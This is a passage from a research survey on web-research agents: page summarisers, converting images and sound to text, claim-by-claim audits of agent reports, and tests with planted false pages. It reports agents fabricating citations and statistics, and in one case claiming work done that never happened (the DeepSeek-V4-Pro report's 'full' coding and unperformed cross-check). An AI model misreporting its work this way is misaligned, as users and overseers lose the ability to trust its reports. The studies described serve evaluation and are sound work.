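A separate summariser receives a goal but not the agent's reasons for opening the page. In *SimpleSearch-VL*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches the web to answer questions about images and uses its own model to summarise pages. The model reads each opened page with a stated goal and writes a short summary, and only that summary stays in the agent's history.

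The agent averaged 69.7% on four tests when it wrote its own summaries. It averaged 67.9% when a separate model of the same size, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote them, and 67.2% when a larger one, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, did. Dai and colleagues suggest that the agent learned during training which details it would need, which would explain why the larger model didn't do better. However, both gaps are under 3 points and could be due to chance. Three of the four tests used only 100 questions, and the standard error of such a difference would be around 3 points if the runs had used separate samples.

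The gain in speed is more straightforward. On two machines, the agent was 28.5% faster when it wrote its own summaries than when a separate 8B model wrote them, because both machines could run the agent instead of one being set aside for the summariser. The builder also has one fewer model to pay for and maintain.

Two studies of summaries of an agent's past steps, rather than of web pages, support the idea that the fit between summariser and agent matters. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a coding agent solved 53.3% of its tasks with its own summaries, but only 37.3% and 28.0% with those of two other models. The test had only 25 tasks, and changing the summariser made little difference under another method of shortening the history. In *ReSum* (2025), web agents did better with a summariser trained for the job than with the same model before that training.

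An agent that writes its own summary of a page can still leave out details it will need later. It can tailor the summary to its reason for opening the page, but not to questions that arise ten steps later, when the full text is no longer in its history. Agents that hand work to sub-agents also depend on summaries, which can be false.

### Quotations as a safeguard

Some builders ask for the original wording alongside the summary. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) instructs its page summariser to return three fields: an explanation of why the material is relevant, the evidence as "verbatim excerpts or minimally edited passages", and a short summary based on that evidence. The agent can then check the summary against the excerpts for distortion. But the summariser still chooses the excerpts, and allowing small edits makes it harder for a program to check them against the page.

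Munin's rule is stricter, since its reader must quote an exact supporting sentence. Even so, Fischer and colleagues found that in about 9% of the cases where the reader answered, it quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. For longer reports, Munin stores each finding with separate fields for the value, the unit and the quotation. A program can then detect when two papers give different values, and the model writes from the quotations instead of earlier paraphrases.

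Munin's reader also returns one code when it has read a paper and found no answer, and another when it could not read the file, for example because the PDF was a scan. A summary easily hides this difference. If an agent receives "nothing relevant" in both cases, it can't tell whether the paper has no answer or could not be read.

### When a summary is enough

A summary is fairly safe when the agent already has a question that a paraphrase would answer, such as what an article argues, which of twenty papers deserve a full reading, or whether someone has tried an idea before. It is also fairly safe for a fact that many pages repeat, because the agent can recover from one bad summary by searching again.

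For an exact number, date, name or wording, the agent should have the original sentence or table row, with its unit and heading. It should also have the page's original text before claiming that a source doesn't mention something, since a summariser can wrongly report that a page has nothing relevant. If an agent needs a page for several purposes, the harness can save the full text outside the context and let the agent read it again with each new question. That avoids a second download, but the agent still has to detect that its first summary was not enough.

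## Images, video and speech turned into text (2023–2026)

An agent whose model accepts only text can check a summary by reopening the page and reading it, but it can't compare text converted from a picture, a video or a recording with the original. WebGPT had left out the pictures themselves. Two designs from March 2023 let a text-only model query other models about pictures.

### HuggingGPT and MM-REACT

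*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the ReAct loop to give ChatGPT, which then handled only text, a set of Microsoft's image-recognition models as tools. ChatGPT received a file path in place of each image. The path reveals nothing about the picture, but ChatGPT could copy it into a request for, say, a list of the objects in the image. Each request began with the word "Assistant". When a program found that word, it identified the requested model, ran it on the file and added the result to the conversation as text.

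A caption is already text, but other results have to be converted into it. An object detector draws boxes around objects, so Yang and colleagues wrote each box as the object's name followed by the coordinates of two opposite corners. ChatGPT could sometimes work out from these coordinates which object was on the left.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) let ChatGPT choose from the models that developers share on the website Hugging Face. ChatGPT split the user's request into tasks. For each task, a program found the models of the right type and ranked them by downloads, and ChatGPT picked one of the top few from their descriptions. Shen and colleagues thought downloads reflect quality to some extent, but a popular model can still be poor at the kind of image the user has supplied.

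Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the image models in their design could make mistakes, that the right model for a task could be missing, and that words might not be the best form for some visual tasks. They showed examples instead of accuracy figures because they had no suitable test questions with known answers.

### What the text leaves out

In one of HuggingGPT's examples, a user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. ChatGPT plans four tasks: describe the image, classify it, detect the objects in it, and answer the question "what's the animal doing?" Only the model for the last task receives a question. The other three produce the same output whatever the user wants to know, so they may leave out the detail the user needs.

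In research, the important question often comes up after the media has been converted to text. One test task is to find the two-word name painted on a vintage machine outside an English museum. "A steam engine in front of a white museum building" would be an accurate caption but would leave out the name, "Queen Victoria". An agent can call the converter again with a better question if the harness has kept the image and the agent suspects there is a name to read.

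A chart loses its values if the converter reduces it to a sentence such as "sales rose steadily after 2019". A speech transcript usually omits the speaker's voice and the background sounds. A misheard name can also be transcribed as the correctly spelled name of someone else. The agent then searches for that name and may well find plenty of pages about the wrong person.

### Speech recognition that invents text

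Speech recognition can also produce sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper as it stood in 2023. Many transcriptions were highly accurate, but roughly 1% contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the recording. Of these invented passages, 38% were explicitly harmful, for instance because they described violence or made false associations. Invented passages were more common when a larger share of the recording had no speech, which affected people with aphasia, a language disorder, more than a control group.

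An invented sentence is a silent failure because it reads like the rest of the transcript. If each transcription independently had a 1% chance of containing one, an agent that relied on 50 transcriptions would have about a 39% chance of receiving at least one invented sentence.

Newer tests of agents count a broader range of mistakes in understanding sound. *OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports audio error rates of 14.4% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro and 33.9% for the open model Qwen-3-Omni, counting any failure to perceive the audio correctly, not just invented words. The tasks were also deliberately hard, and both models received the sound itself, so these figures don't show that speech recognition has got worse since Whisper.

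### How one misheard clip misdirects a search

*Omni-DeepSearch* (May 2026) shows what can happen after such a mistake. It has 640 tasks that begin with one or more sound clips and a question. The agent has to recognise something in the clips, such as a speaker, a piece of music or a machine, and then search for text, images or videos. Most questions follow a chain of links between Wikipedia topics, with at least five links when the answer is in text. The team used GPT-5 to remove questions that a model could answer without the sound or without searching.

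In one task, the model had to identify a film from four clips and answer a question about an executive whom one of the film's production companies had hired in late 2025. The clips pointed to *John Wick*: they contained the voice of the actor Alfie Allen, a Marilyn Manson song, a barking beagle and a Ford Mustang engine. The model mistook the voice for Simon Pegg's or Nick Frost's, attributed the song to a band that doesn't exist, and concluded that the film was *The World's End*, one of the three comedies known as the Cornetto Trilogy. It then searched for the production company's hiring news with "Cornetto Trilogy" in the query and used all ten searches on the wrong films.

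A model can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct identification. In another task, the model correctly recognised Cillian Murphy's voice and assumed that the film was *Oppenheimer*. It then mistook the roar of a Boeing 747 for an atomic explosion. The film was *Inception*, which also features Murphy and has important scenes on a 747. The model again spent ten searches on the wrong film without questioning its first guess.

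To find out how much such errors matter, the team asked two models only to name the right starting point, then gave them the starting point and tested them again.

| Test | Gemini-3-Pro | Mimo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the starting point from the clips | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| Answers the full question | 43.4% | 11.7% |
| Answers the full question when given the starting point | 50.0% | 22.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro answered more questions correctly than it could name starting points for, so a wrong first guess doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The wording of the question and the search results sometimes help the model correct the guess. Even with the right starting point, the model failed half the tasks, so later steps also have serious problems. Mimo-V2.5, the best open model in the comparison, nearly doubled its score when given the starting point.

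Results varied widely by kind of sound. Gemini-3-Pro named the right starting point for 75% of the speech clips but only 12.5% of the music clips. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, there were only about two dozen clips of each kind. On background sounds, Gemini-3-Pro scored lower with the starting point (25.0%) than in the main test without it (36.7%), probably by chance.

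A misread image can misdirect a search in the same way. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 questions that each require about 12 intermediate conclusions. One begins with a photo of an iPhone 15 Pro Max. The phone's titanium frame leads to the SR-71 spy plane, then to a flight simulator, a museum and the Smithsonian Institution, and the answer is a word on a shirt in a government video. A model that mistook the phone for a Samsung also got the processor, aircraft and museum wrong.

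Their scoring method takes this dependence into account. The credit for conclusion j is

sⱼ = aⱼ × (the product of sₖ over all conclusions k that j directly depends on),

where aⱼ is 1 if the response states conclusion j correctly and 0 otherwise. If the first conclusion is wrong, everything that depends on it scores zero, even a later guess that happens to be right. Guo and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-VL-235B the same questions with and without the images. The average share of conclusions that earned credit was 34.2% with images and 21.6% without (95% interval for the gain: 6.9 to 18.9 points). It answered 8 questions correctly with images and 4 without.

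### Right object, wrong evidence

An agent can also identify an object correctly and lose track of it later. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 140 tasks. Each task includes a question and images, such as screenshots, charts or tables, and requires a report with citations. Half the total score depends on the evidence, 30% on whether the text agrees with the images, and 20% on the writing.

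For part of the evidence score, a judge model (Gemini-2.5-Pro) compared the report with an expert's written description of what anyone could see in the task's images. A report scoring below 6 out of 10 failed. This test of image reading therefore also relies on converting images into text, although the expert knew the question when writing the description.

Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest total score, and its claims matched their cited sources better than those of any other system. But it passed the image check on only 50 of the 140 tasks, compared with 65 for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it runs on. Huang and colleagues found that the agent more often confused one person or thing with another. It would identify something correctly at first, then, after several rounds of searching and summarising, attach the name to the wrong evidence in the report. This happened especially when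 it combined overlapping sources.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the agent with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed only four more tasks than the agent. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is fairer because the agent uses the same underlying model, though luck could explain part of the 15-task gap. The pass rates also depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate fell from 38.6% to 26.4% when GPT-5.2 judged its reports.

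### Tasks that image search reduces to text

An agent can score well on many older image tests without being able to interpret images. It can submit the picture to a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures on the web and returns the titles of their pages. One of those titles often names the object, and the agent can then find the remaining information through text searches. In *VisBrowse-Bench*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with 169 questions that each need at least three steps and two pieces of visual evidence.

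One question starts with a poster for *Iron Man*. The agent has to recognise the actor at the top right, find the acclaimed 2023 film he appeared in, and say who played the character dressed in black in a scene by a lake in Princeton. Claude-4.6-Opus recognised Robert Downey Jr. and, before searching, named *Oppenheimer* and both actors in the lake scene from memory. It only had to find out which of the two wears black, a detail that text about the film rarely mentions.

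Zhang and colleagues gave every model the starting image and varied the tools. The full set included the text tools plus image search, reverse image search and cropping.

| Model | No tools | Text search and page reading | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 27.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
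| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 13.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

Only Kimi-K2.5 improved greatly with the image tools. Claude-4.6-Opus got about nine-tenths of its best score without them, so many of the questions can still be answered with text tools and memory, despite their design. Claude-4.6-Sonnet did worse with the image tools, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to incorrect use. With 169 questions, though, a 5-point difference in either direction could be due to chance.

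In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also got mixed results from adding tools. On their own questions about real-world images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3% without search, 45.0% with image search and 46.0% with both image and text search. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.3% with image search alone but 39.3% with both.

Newer agents' tools still use the 2023 approach. The agent in Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), *MTA-Agent*, can view the user's picture directly, but its image search returns only text descriptions of the pictures it finds. Training made the agent use reverse image search more often to identify things, in 79% of tasks, up from 55%, and extract text from the image itself less often. Its accuracy also rose, from 40.9% to 54.6% for the larger version, so relying more on search was sensible on those tests. But if the search service misidentifies the picture, the agent receives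 the wrong name as ordinary text.

### Direct input compared with converters

Many current models accept images and sound as well as text, so a builder can often do without a converter. OmniGAIA provides the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It extends the idea of GAIA to 360 tasks that combine a video with its soundtrack or an image with a recording. The tasks also require web searches or calculations, and the videos run from 20 seconds to 39 minutes. To write the tasks, Li and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash describe the recordings and another model connect the descriptions with facts from the web. Three people then checked every task against the original media.

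In the main test, all models received the media directly. Gemini-3-Pro solved 62.5% of the tasks and Qwen-3-Omni 13.3%. Li and colleagues also classified the errors, and a single run could contain several.

| Kind of error | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen-3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceived images or video | 15.3% | 31.7% |
| Misperceived sound | 14.4% | 33.9% |
| Used tools ineffectively | 35.3% | 81.1% |
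| Reasoned wrongly | 15.8% | 79.7% |

They then withheld the images, the sound or both from the agent and let it question a converter about them. In the table, each agent's converter is another copy of the same model, so the same abilities are available in every row.

| What the agent receives | Gemini-3-Flash | Tool calls | Qwen-3-Omni | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All media directly | 51.7% | 4.4 | 13.3% | 0.2 |
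| Sound through a converter | 50.0% | 7.6 | 15.8% | 0.8 |
| Images and video through a converter | 43.3% | 6.8 | 12.2% | 0.5 |
| Everything through a converter | 46.4% | 9.4 | 15.0% | 2.0 |

Gemini-3-Flash lost 8.4 points when it had to ask about images and video, but hardly anything when it had to ask about sound. A transcript may carry most of what these tasks need from a recording, whereas a description of a video leaves out much more. Converting everything did less harm than converting the images alone, which is odd, but random variation of a few points would explain it. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the descriptions behind the tasks, which may have made the tasks easier for it, but this would probably help it in every row.

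Qwen-3-Omni did slightly better in two of the three converter settings than with direct input. Qwen agents scored highest when a different model did part of the work. Qwen-3-VL, which sees images but can't hear, scored 18.1% with Qwen-3-Omni as its audio converter. Qwen-3, which handles only text, scored 17.2% with Qwen-3-Omni describing everything. Better perception can't explain these results, because Qwen-3-Omni still did the listening. It rarely used tools when it received the media directly, while the other two agents made more than two calls per task. Their gains may therefore have come from asking and searching more. The gains were also limited to easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, every converter setting scored below direct input, though only by a few tasks.

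Li and colleagues recommend giving media directly to strong models, and converting it to text first for weak models or those that cannot take that type of input. Their results support this for images and video, but for sound the choice made little difference to the strong model's accuracy.

### Errors inside the model

Direct input removes one rewriting step, but the model can still misperceive what it receives. Every mistake about *John Wick* and *Inception* came from models that heard the clips themselves. Such mistakes are also hard to reduce through training. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen-3-Omni on successful runs and corrected errors, ineffective tool use fell from 81.1% to 59.4%, but image errors fell only from 31.7% to 30.3% and sound errors from 33.9% to 31.9%.

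Text the agent has read can also influence what it reports seeing. One *Omni-DeepSearch* task asks how many rows of panels make up the main block of Yale's rare book library. The agent found a clear photo showing five rows, but it had already read about the library's six-storey book stack, and it listed six rows and answered six. That earlier text could not have influenced a converter without access to the agent's history.

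Adding vision can make other parts of a report worse. In MMDeepResearch-Bench, the text-only Qwen 3 passed the image check on 17.1% of tasks, and the version with vision passed it on 43.6%. But the version with vision scored only 18.3 for agreement between claims and cited sources, compared with 35.6 for the text-only version, and its total score was slightly lower. Huang and colleagues found that it more often misread small details such as numerals, dates, labels and table cells, and that these errors could carry over into the rest of the report.

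Errors are also easier to find afterwards with a converter, because its output stays in the history as text that a person or a second converter can compare with the image. A model that takes in the image directly may reach a conclusion without writing down what it saw, but it can look again. Li and colleagues' trained agent, for example, can reload a chosen stretch of video or sound, or a cropped part of an image, at full detail. The model must still recognise that its first reading may be wrong, and in the two film tasks it never did.

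## Audits of finished reports and of the steps behind them (2025–2026)

When a page reader drops a table cell or a speech-to-text converter gets a name wrong, the user sees only the resulting sentence in a report. A score for the whole report doesn't show where the error arose. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began checking reports claim by claim, and then tracing faulty claims back through the agent's steps.

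In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran an early test that covered only citations. The center took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in all. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The center chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

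When the tools couldn't answer accurately, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other websites. Paid chatbots gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. The testers saw only the answers, and some of the publishers blocked AI crawlers, so the testers couldn't tell whether the search had failed to return an article or the model had received it and used it incorrectly.

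### How an audit works

An audit separates these cases by comparing the report with what the tools returned. The auditor, usually a language model, first splits the report into claims that can be true or false on their own. For example, "The trial enrolled 90 patients and ended in May 2018" becomes two claims. The auditor then searches the tool outputs for passages that support each claim and labels the claim. The table shows the main labels, using the acne trial again.

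| Label | What the tools returned | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A registry page giving 90 | "90 patients", citing the registry |
| Misattributed | A registry page giving 90 | "90 patients", citing a news article that has no figure |
| Fabricated | No enrolment figure | "120 patients" |
| Missing | A registry page giving 90 | Nothing about enrolment |

As in WebGPT's grading, a claim can match its cited source and still be false, as when a report says "80 patients" and cites the faulty copy of the registry.

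Some audits use finer labels. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) allow for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and specify that a page the auditor failed to fetch does not contradict a claim. They also separate whether the cited source supports the claim from whether all the available sources together do. *DEER*, another test of research reports, also checks claims without citations, because an agent could otherwise improve its score by citing less.

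The auditor must also see the same text the agent saw. An auditor that downloads the pages again with a better page reader may find a table the agent never received and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the documents stored in the agent's log.

An audit also has to check that each number is attached to the right source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by agents that run their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values attached to the wrong source, much like the mixed-up identities in multimodal reports. A program that only searched the log for each number would have accepted those 47.

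Both human and automatic checkers make mistakes. In *DeepFact* (2026), unaided experts correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers. Their accuracy reached 90.9% when they reviewed judgments over several rounds instead of labelling once. The paper's automatic checker scored 83.4%, well above earlier checkers.

Even a checker with that accuracy can distort the measured error rate. Suppose it is right 83.4% of the time on both good and bad claims, and 10 of a report's 100 claims are bad. It would flag about 8 of the bad claims and 15 of the good ones, so the report would appear to have 23 bad claims instead of 10. The equal accuracy on good and bad claims is an assumption, but the example shows why small differences between audited systems mean little.

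### Good scores for poorly supported reports

A grader who reads only the finished report can miss serious faults. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a DeepSeek-V4-Pro report which stated that the agent had coded two historical texts "in full", although the downloads had ended with a notice that the content was truncated. The report also described a cross-check of 44 catalogued passages, but the agent never carried out the check. A model grader gave the report full marks on every dimension.

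*DiffResearch* (2026) compared faster and slower ways of generating reports and found almost no difference in the reports' automatic quality scores. In a manual audit of ten of the reports, the stored sources fully supported only 14 of 50 important claims, partly supported 10 and did not establish the other 26. Of 76 citations, 41 fully supported the claim beside them.

With so few claims, the 52% that lacked support could easily be 40% or 65% in a larger sample. The causes are more informative than the percentage. The academic search service Semantic Scholar often returned only bibliographic details or papers on other topics, and the agent then wrote more than these results could support. *DiffResearch* identifies weak retrieval as the main bottleneck, but the model could have written that it lacked the evidence instead of making unsupported claims.

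Larger audits also find weak support for the claims in reports. *DeepTRACE* found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which covers seven systems and four datasets, reports that agents also make claims stronger than the evidence warrants. If a source says that a treatment helped some patients in one trial, the report might say that it works. Neither "supported" nor "fabricated" describes such a claim well.

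CLAIMPROBE, an audit from August 2026, found omitted evidence and misattributed claims in reports whose quality scores stayed stable. Its developers also built CLAIMWRITER, which replaces the part of the agent that writes the report, and it cut fabrication by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. If both writers received the same tool outputs, 62% to 78% of the fabrication was avoidable without better tools. The remaining errors could come from the writer or the evidence.

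Rewriting the report takes less work than repeating the research, so the writing stage is a practical place to intervene. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) goes further and argues that agents should record the link between each claim and its evidence as they write. It also calls for tests that measure how hard it is for a reader to check a claim, since a correct citation to a 200-page PDF may be of little use.

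### FINDER and DEFT

An audit of claims shows what is wrong with a report but not necessarily why. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, December 2025) introduced a test called FINDER and a classification of failures, DEFT. FINDER has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Experts expanded the tasks from an earlier test and added 419 checklist items on matters such as structure and required content.

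To build DEFT, the team had five language models analyse agents' runs and propose names for the failures they found. Models and human experts then merged these proposals into 14 failure modes, based on about 1,000 reports. The modes fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.14% | Shallow analysis (11.09%), misunderstood requirements (10.55%) |
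| Retrieval | 33.10% | Too little outside information (16.30%), no proper verification (8.72%) |
| Generation | 38.76% | Fabrication (18.95%), departures from the requested content (10.73%) |

Fabrication was the most common of DEFT's 14 failure modes. DEFT calls it "strategic content fabrication", though no one can tell from the reports whether any strategy was involved. In one case reported by The Decoder, a system listed 24 references and claimed to have verified every one, but some links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research.

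The retrieval share includes agents that failed to start a search or didn't compare conflicting sources, as well as searches that found too little, so it is not a measure of bad tools. Some of the generation share may also begin with retrieval, because reports with too little outside information tended to have more fabrication. This is only a correlation, since a model that is worse at searching might also be worse at writing accurately.

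The balance between the groups varies a lot from agent to agent. DEFT converts the number of failures E in a group into a score

S = D × cos((E / D) × π/2),

where D is the number of tasks, here 100. The cosine falls slowly at first, so 23 failures still give a score of 93.5. Solving for E recovers the number of failures from the published scores.

| Agent | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation | Retrieval as a share of the total |
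|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 | 39% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 23 | 46 | 70 | 33% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 | 29% |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 | 26% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini presumably use the same search tools, but o3 had 28 more retrieval failures, so the tools alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Some of it may come from the labelling, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, which assigned the labels, agreed well with human experts on two other agents.

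### DeepHalluBench

In January 2026, Zhan, Fan and colleagues introduced DeepHalluBench in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* to examine an agent's intermediate claims as well as its final report. They tested five commercial agents and an open-source one from Salesforce. Because commercial agents don't provide full logs, the team reconstructed their plans, searches and summaries from what the agents' websites displayed.

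The audit first checks each claim in a report against the documents it cites. If those don't support the claim, it checks everything else the agent retrieved. A claim supported only by an uncited document counts as misattributed, and a claim with no support anywhere counts as fabricated. For intermediate claims, the audit also accepts reasonable conclusions from earlier supported ones. The grounding error rate is then

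(fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

Four agents have nearly the same total but different breakdowns. Salesforce's agent has the highest total but would rank second on fabrication alone.

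These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They ran two other open-source agents on 322 candidates from three earlier tests. From each test they kept the 25 questions with the highest average score on four kinds of failure, including fabrication, and added 25 questions with no valid answer. If an agent made grounding errors in 22% of its claims on the selected questions but only 10% on the rejected ones, its rate over all 322 candidates would be about 13%, assuming equal numbers of claims per question. The 10% is made up, because nobody measured the six agents on the rejected questions.

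Comparisons between the agents are safer than the rates themselves, though a different selection could change the order. The results on unanswerable questions also show why a low fabrication rate isn't enough. Salesforce's agent correctly reported that 20 of the 25 unanswerable questions had no answer, but it solved none of the 25 answerable questions with short answers. Gemini solved 3 of those and recognised none of the unanswerable ones. Each agent had two attempts at each question and needed only one success.

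The agents also left out relevant material that their searches had returned. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and looked at the quarter of groups most relevant to each question. Agents used nothing from 83.6% of the small groups, compared with 74.4% of the large ones. A fact that appears on only one page is therefore more likely to be left out, even after the search finds it. For example, a trial's enrolment count may appear only in the registry.

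### How an early error spreads

To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues drew a graph for each run. They linked each false claim to any later false claims that followed from it and to any later actions the agent planned based on it. If an agent wrongly concludes that a company was founded in 1998, it may search for events in that year and then repeat the date in its report. The links lead back from the error in the report to the first false claim.

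For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent had fewer of these errors early on, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third. The other three agents didn't show enough of their intermediate work for this analysis.

The links don't prove that correcting the first error would have prevented the later ones. An agent could make the same mistake twice because two pages misled it in the same way, for example. Planned actions based on earlier false claims were rare, at 0.2% to 1.8% of actions. Errors therefore seem to spread mostly through later claims that repeat or build on earlier false ones, and less through misdirected searches.

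### Errors between sub-agents

In agents that divide the work, a claim can pass through several models before it reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems in which one sub-agent condenses search results, another writes research notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They judged each sub-agent only against the material it had received, so accurately repeating a false claim from that material did not count as an error.

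They traced each poorly supported sentence backwards from the report and stopped at the first sub-agent that had made an error.

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were faulty citations, and some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to internal notes instead of sources. In TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics cited to sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still earned quality scores competitive with MS-Agent's.

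Stopping at the first error found makes the orchestrator look worse. If a note-writing sub-agent invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator alone. AI-Q's note-writer made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, but only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports were attributed to it. Another possible reason for this gap is that the orchestrator left many of the bad notes unused.

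Summaries of single pages did best in this audit. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sampled sentences from these summaries had a mistake, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries, which combine all the pages from a search. But the error rate doesn't count omissions, such as leaving out the enrolment count, so a low rate is compatible with the omissions that Munin's developers found.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q. Replacing the notes with extracts from the cited pages raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

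### Tool calls that the agent never made

Other failures begin before a tool has returned anything. *Why Deep Research Agents Fail* (Sashank, 2025) describes a study by Atla, which sells software for evaluating agents, of Hugging Face's open-source agent Open Deep Research. The agent failed about 40% of the text-only GAIA questions at the easiest level. Annotators read the failed runs step by step and labelled each error.

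Planning errors were the most common, above all tool calls that the agent should have made but didn't. Reasoning errors, including hallucinated information, were the other main kind. Better search or page reading would not directly fix an agent that stops too soon.

However, making more tool calls doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sources that research agents cite support the agents' claims. They found that accuracy fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

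Atla's main example of a skipped call is an agent that fails to scroll down a page. The agent should have scrolled, but it only needed to because the tool showed part of the page. It might have answered correctly if the tool had returned the whole page. An annotator who labels the agent's actions will record a planning error, but examining the tool outputs would show that the agent received a partial page.

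Atla also asked annotators to mark the step after which the agent could no longer recover, and they usually chose exactly the same step. When people could correct the agent during a run, its success rate rose from 58.6% to 78.6%. Corrections from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini made almost no difference. People can thus often recognise a mistake in time to save the run, though the models of mid-2025 could not.

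*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, presented at ICML 2026, classifies errors as system-level or task-level. A page reader timing out would presumably be a system-level error, and misreading the question a task-level one. The failure to scroll doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on both the tool's design and the agent's decision.

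### How many failures come from the tools?

None of these studies measures the share of failures caused by tool outputs. DEFT's 33.10% for retrieval comes closest, but it includes poor decisions by the agent and may leave out fabrication that began with a missing page, so it can't be read as an upper or lower limit. Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as an outside source and don't audit it. Hirsch and colleagues stop at the retrieved document, so they can't attribute a failure to the tool that supplied it.

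The studies also look for errors at different points in the run. Zhan and colleagues look for the earliest error, Hirsch and colleagues for the one closest to the finished report, and Atla for the one after which the run can't recover. Suppose a page reader drops the enrolment field, the agent doesn't try another page, and the orchestrator writes "120 patients". Atla's annotators would probably record a skipped tool call, and Zhan and colleagues a fabrication. Hirsch and colleagues would record a hallucination by the orchestrator. All three descriptions are correct, but they leave out the page reader's failure to return the enrolment field.

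To measure a tool's contribution, researchers have to change its output and run the agent again. BrowseComp-Plus did this by giving GPT-4.1 the supporting documents directly, and most of the model's failures disappeared. But with the same keyword search, GPT-5 answered almost four times as many questions as GPT-4.1, so a stronger model could overcome many of the failures that this comparison would attribute to the search tool.

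## Tests with unreliable, irrelevant and planted pages (mid-2026)

An audit may find the same false claim in a report and in a page the agent retrieved, but the agent might have written the claim without that page. Repeating the run rarely shows whether the page was the cause, because the agent words its queries differently each time and may not retrieve the page again. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, add that bad evidence is rare in the document collections of standard tests, so there are few such failures to study. In July 2026 they replaced the search tool with a simulator and chose the kind of document each search returned.

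### A search tool that invents its results

When an agent in DeepStress sends a query, the open model Gemma-4-31B writes one document in reply, with a title, an address and a paragraph of about 100 words. The experimenter sets in advance how likely the document is to look trustworthy, to be relevant and to be accurate. The simulator draws each property separately, so a document can look untrustworthy and still be accurate.

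Gemma writes accurate documents from the test's own supporting evidence and is instructed to introduce severe errors into false ones. Dubious-looking documents have a sensational style and a web address from a public list of fake and misleading websites. Irrelevant documents are accurate paragraphs about other test questions.

One query was about the composer Claude Debussy's use of orchestral colour. The dubious-looking document begins "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game", but its facts are right. The false one is written in a calm tone but describes him as a 17th-century Baroque composer who invented the rules of the fugue. The irrelevant one is about the siege of Sparta in 272 BC.

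Three people checked a sample of 50 documents. They agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time on trustworthiness and 85.5% on accuracy. Most disagreements on accuracy were about documents that were meant to be accurate but seemed to the checkers to contain errors.

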